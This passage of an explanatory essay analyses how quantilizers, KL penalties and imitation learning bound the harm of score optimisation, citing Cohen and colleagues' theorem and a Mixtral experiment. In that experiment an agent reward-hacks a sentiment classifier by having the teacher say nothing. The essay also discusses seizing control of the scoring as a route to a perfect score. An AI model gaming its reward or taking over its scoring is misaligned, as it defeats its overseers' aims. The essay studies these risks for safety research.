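Total variation distance, KL divergence, MAUVE and AUROC have the same values in both cases, because none of them depends on the score. Perplexity even ranks the two email models compared earlier in the wrong order. At q = 0.01, the one with the lower perplexity would send E every time, and the other would send it 1% of the time.

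An average measure does give a guarantee if it is small enough. If no output does more than a maximum harm M, the model's expected harm exceeds people's by at most M times the total variation distance (TV), so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of people + M × TV)/q

This limit is useful only when the distance is much smaller than q. In the example, the distance is 0.11, so at q = 0.01 the limit is 11 times the maximum harm and rules out nothing. The detector results for current assistants imply distances of about 0.97.

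A better test uses the score itself. The designer draws many model outputs, finds the score that the top 1% of them reach, and counts how many human texts reach it. In the example, nine in ten samples of 1,000 human replies would contain none that reach it, and finding none is strong evidence of an excess. The test needs no list of suspicious categories and no correction for testing hundreds of them, because the score picks out one region in advance.

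Passing the test would not show that selection is safe. People and the model might reach the threshold equally often, but people might do so with clever solutions and the model with invented rules. The designer would have to compare the content of the high-scoring texts, and only 1% of the human sample would be available for that.

### Why imitation training controls the wrong divergence

Many developers limit selection differently. They use reinforcement learning to train a model to earn a high score, and penalise it for moving away from an imitation model, as measured by KL(S|Q). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this penalty may not keep the system close to people.

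Let P be the distribution of what people do, Q the imitation model's, and S the final system's. Imitation training lowers KL(P|Q), and the penalty keeps KL(S|Q) low. Safety requires a low KL(S|P), which is infinite if the system ever does something that people never do. Cohen and colleagues show with a two-outcome example that KL(P|Q) and KL(S|Q) can be tiny while KL(S|P) is infinite. Suppose people never cite an invented rule, the imitation model does so 1% of the time, and the final system copies the imitation model exactly. Then KL(P|Q) is 0.01 nats and KL(S|Q) is zero, but KL(S|P) is infinite.

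In general,

KL(S|P) = KL(S|Q) + the average of ln(Q/P) over the system's outputs

The last term is the model's log ratio on what the system selects. For the quantilizer that sends only E, KL(S|Q) is 4.595 nats and the log ratio adds 4.615, so the system is about twice as far from people as the designer calculated.

Human demonstrations are not enough to calculate KL(S|P), as *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes for agents that learn from an expert. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves guarantees for divergences in this direction, but it assumes a cap on the ratio for whole sequences when the teacher's feedback consists of actions. Even a cap of 1.01 per token would allow a ratio of about 21,000 over a thousand tokens.

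### What an ideal imitator does in novel situations

Better imitation might seem to solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that it need not, using an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could be producing people's actions. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights as it observes people. The proof runs roughly as follows:

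1. Take any program that predicts people well.
2. Write a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on earns nearly the highest possible score.
3. The twin needs only Δ extra bits, mainly to describe the event and the scoring rule, so its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so human data cannot change their relative weights.
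5. Once it happens, the imitator gives the twin's behaviour a probability of roughly 2^−Δ, and a system can switch to that behaviour at a one-time cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence.

If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the behaviour a probability of about one in a million. The penalty for adopting it would be about 14 nats, no matter how long the system then kept acting. People might never behave that way, in which case the ratio would be infinite.

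More human data barely helps, because it cannot include events that have not happened yet. As simple events occur and enter the data, the surprises that remain take more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that high-scoring behaviour is easy to reach. The claim that this behaviour is harmful depends on the paper's separate assumption that the score is flawed enough for near-perfect scores to be dangerous, for example because the surest way to get a perfect score is to take control of the scoring.

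### The Mixtral experiment

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines. Each time the student replied, a small sentiment classifier rated the reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that rating was the agent's reward. Conversations ended at 256 tokens.

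Each agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, measured against Mixtral. The team trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, each of which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which Mixtral itself gave a high probability to more empty turns. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

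When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average divergence per token, but empty turns were no less frequent than in shorter ones. Their frequency was about the same for the 10-nat agents and higher for the 20-nat agents.

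If an agent always stays within some set of conversations, and its KL divergence from the base model is at most 10 nats, then the base model gives that set a probability of at least e^−10, or 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral, the base model, gives such conversations too much probability, and the agent is further from people than the 10-nat limit suggests.

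That is a judgement, because nobody counted silent teachers. The 10-nat agent was also silent only part of the time. For an agent that is always silent, a budget of 20 nats guarantees only that the probability of silence is at least about 1 in 485 million. Mixtral's training data may contain transcripts with missing lines, which would make silence more common in the data than in classrooms. The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can find a simple, rare behaviour and make it permanent, but weaker evidence about the size of the ratio.

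Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody can run their ideal imitator and that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The experiment also did not test the claim that high-scoring behaviour is simple because it is high-scoring, since silence would be simple under any score.

### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Those minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person instead of acting.

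Suppose the imitator in the email example has not yet ruled out either P or Q as the distribution of people's replies. It accepts with probability 0.60, proposes another time with probability 0.25, and so on down to 0.0001 for E. These probabilities add up to 0.89, so it asks for help the other 11% of the time. As long as the true distribution is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than among people, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to people.

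This is consistent with the finding that finite data cannot cap the ratio for every possible human distribution, because the method assumes that the true distribution is among the hypotheses and has enough initial weight. To keep the risk of wrongly excluding the true distribution below δ, the designer must set the cut-off for plausible hypotheses below δ times its initial weight. The designer has to guess that weight.

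The imitator's requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite even over an infinite future. But long texts could require many requests early on. If the hypotheses disagree by 0.1% on each token, the imitator has only a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-token text without asking for help.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models could replace the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse doing this when mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The approach might also prevent a system from doing anything much better than people can. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that it works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves.

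### Reasons the excess might do little harm

Much of the known excess is harmless. Models overuse em dashes, "emphasize" and characters called Elara, and a system that selected for any of these would be tiresome but not dangerous. However, researchers found these habits because they are frequent and easy to count, so we can infer little from them about rare content. Some known errors also look like E, such as the invented sources in Gemini's news articles. A score based on ratings from people who can't check sources may reward such inventions.

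Models may also give some harmful acts less probability than people do. R is then below 1, and the corrected guarantee is stronger than Taylor's. If a model produced every harmful output at a tenth of the human rate, selecting the top tenth would do no more expected harm than people do without selection. This is plausible for some harms because developers train assistants to avoid threats and insults, which people do send. LeBrun and colleagues' learners also gave most rare genuine sequences too little probability, but that result concerns individual sequences in an artificial language. There seem to be no published comparisons of how often people and models commit the same harmful acts in the same situations.

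*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a broader argument for imitation without added selection. It argues that no person has ever taken control of humanity, so a system that did would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people. An imitator might still learn to pursue some goals optimally instead of as a person would. The paper replies to this objection that a model which imitates people in most contexts but acts optimally in a few special ones would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data.

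Both also worked on the theorem about novel situations, which relies on such a complicated program. The two positions are compatible. The extra complexity makes the program improbable, so someone who samples from the imitator will hardly ever see the program's behaviour, but an optimiser can search for it. Their case for imitation rests on argument rather than measurement, and it concerns extinction, not lesser harms such as invented rules.

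More evidence supports the case for mild selection. A quantilizer that keeps the top hundredth can diverge from the model by at most 4.6 nats, well below the budgets in the Mixtral experiment. To reach 10 nats, it would have to keep only the top 1 in 22,026.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how the risk grows with N. They measure the score's average squared error on the base model's own outputs, so the measurement already includes the model's excess. The loss from trusting a flawed score is then at most about the square root of N times that error, and in some cases nearly that much. In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which performance fell once N exceeded 16. A quarter of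 the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about the rate at which real raters disagree.

These studies measure average quality, so they do not show that N = 16 is safe against a rare and serious harm. But mild selection leaves room for people to check the results. At q = 0.1, E makes up a tenth of what the email system sends, and a reviewer who read 50 replies would have only a 0.5% chance of seeing no case of it. A harm that the model produces once in a million outputs would appear at most once in 100,000 after the same selection. Even at that rate, a reviewer would need to read about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. The reviewer must also recognise the harm, which for an invented company rule means looking up the real rules.
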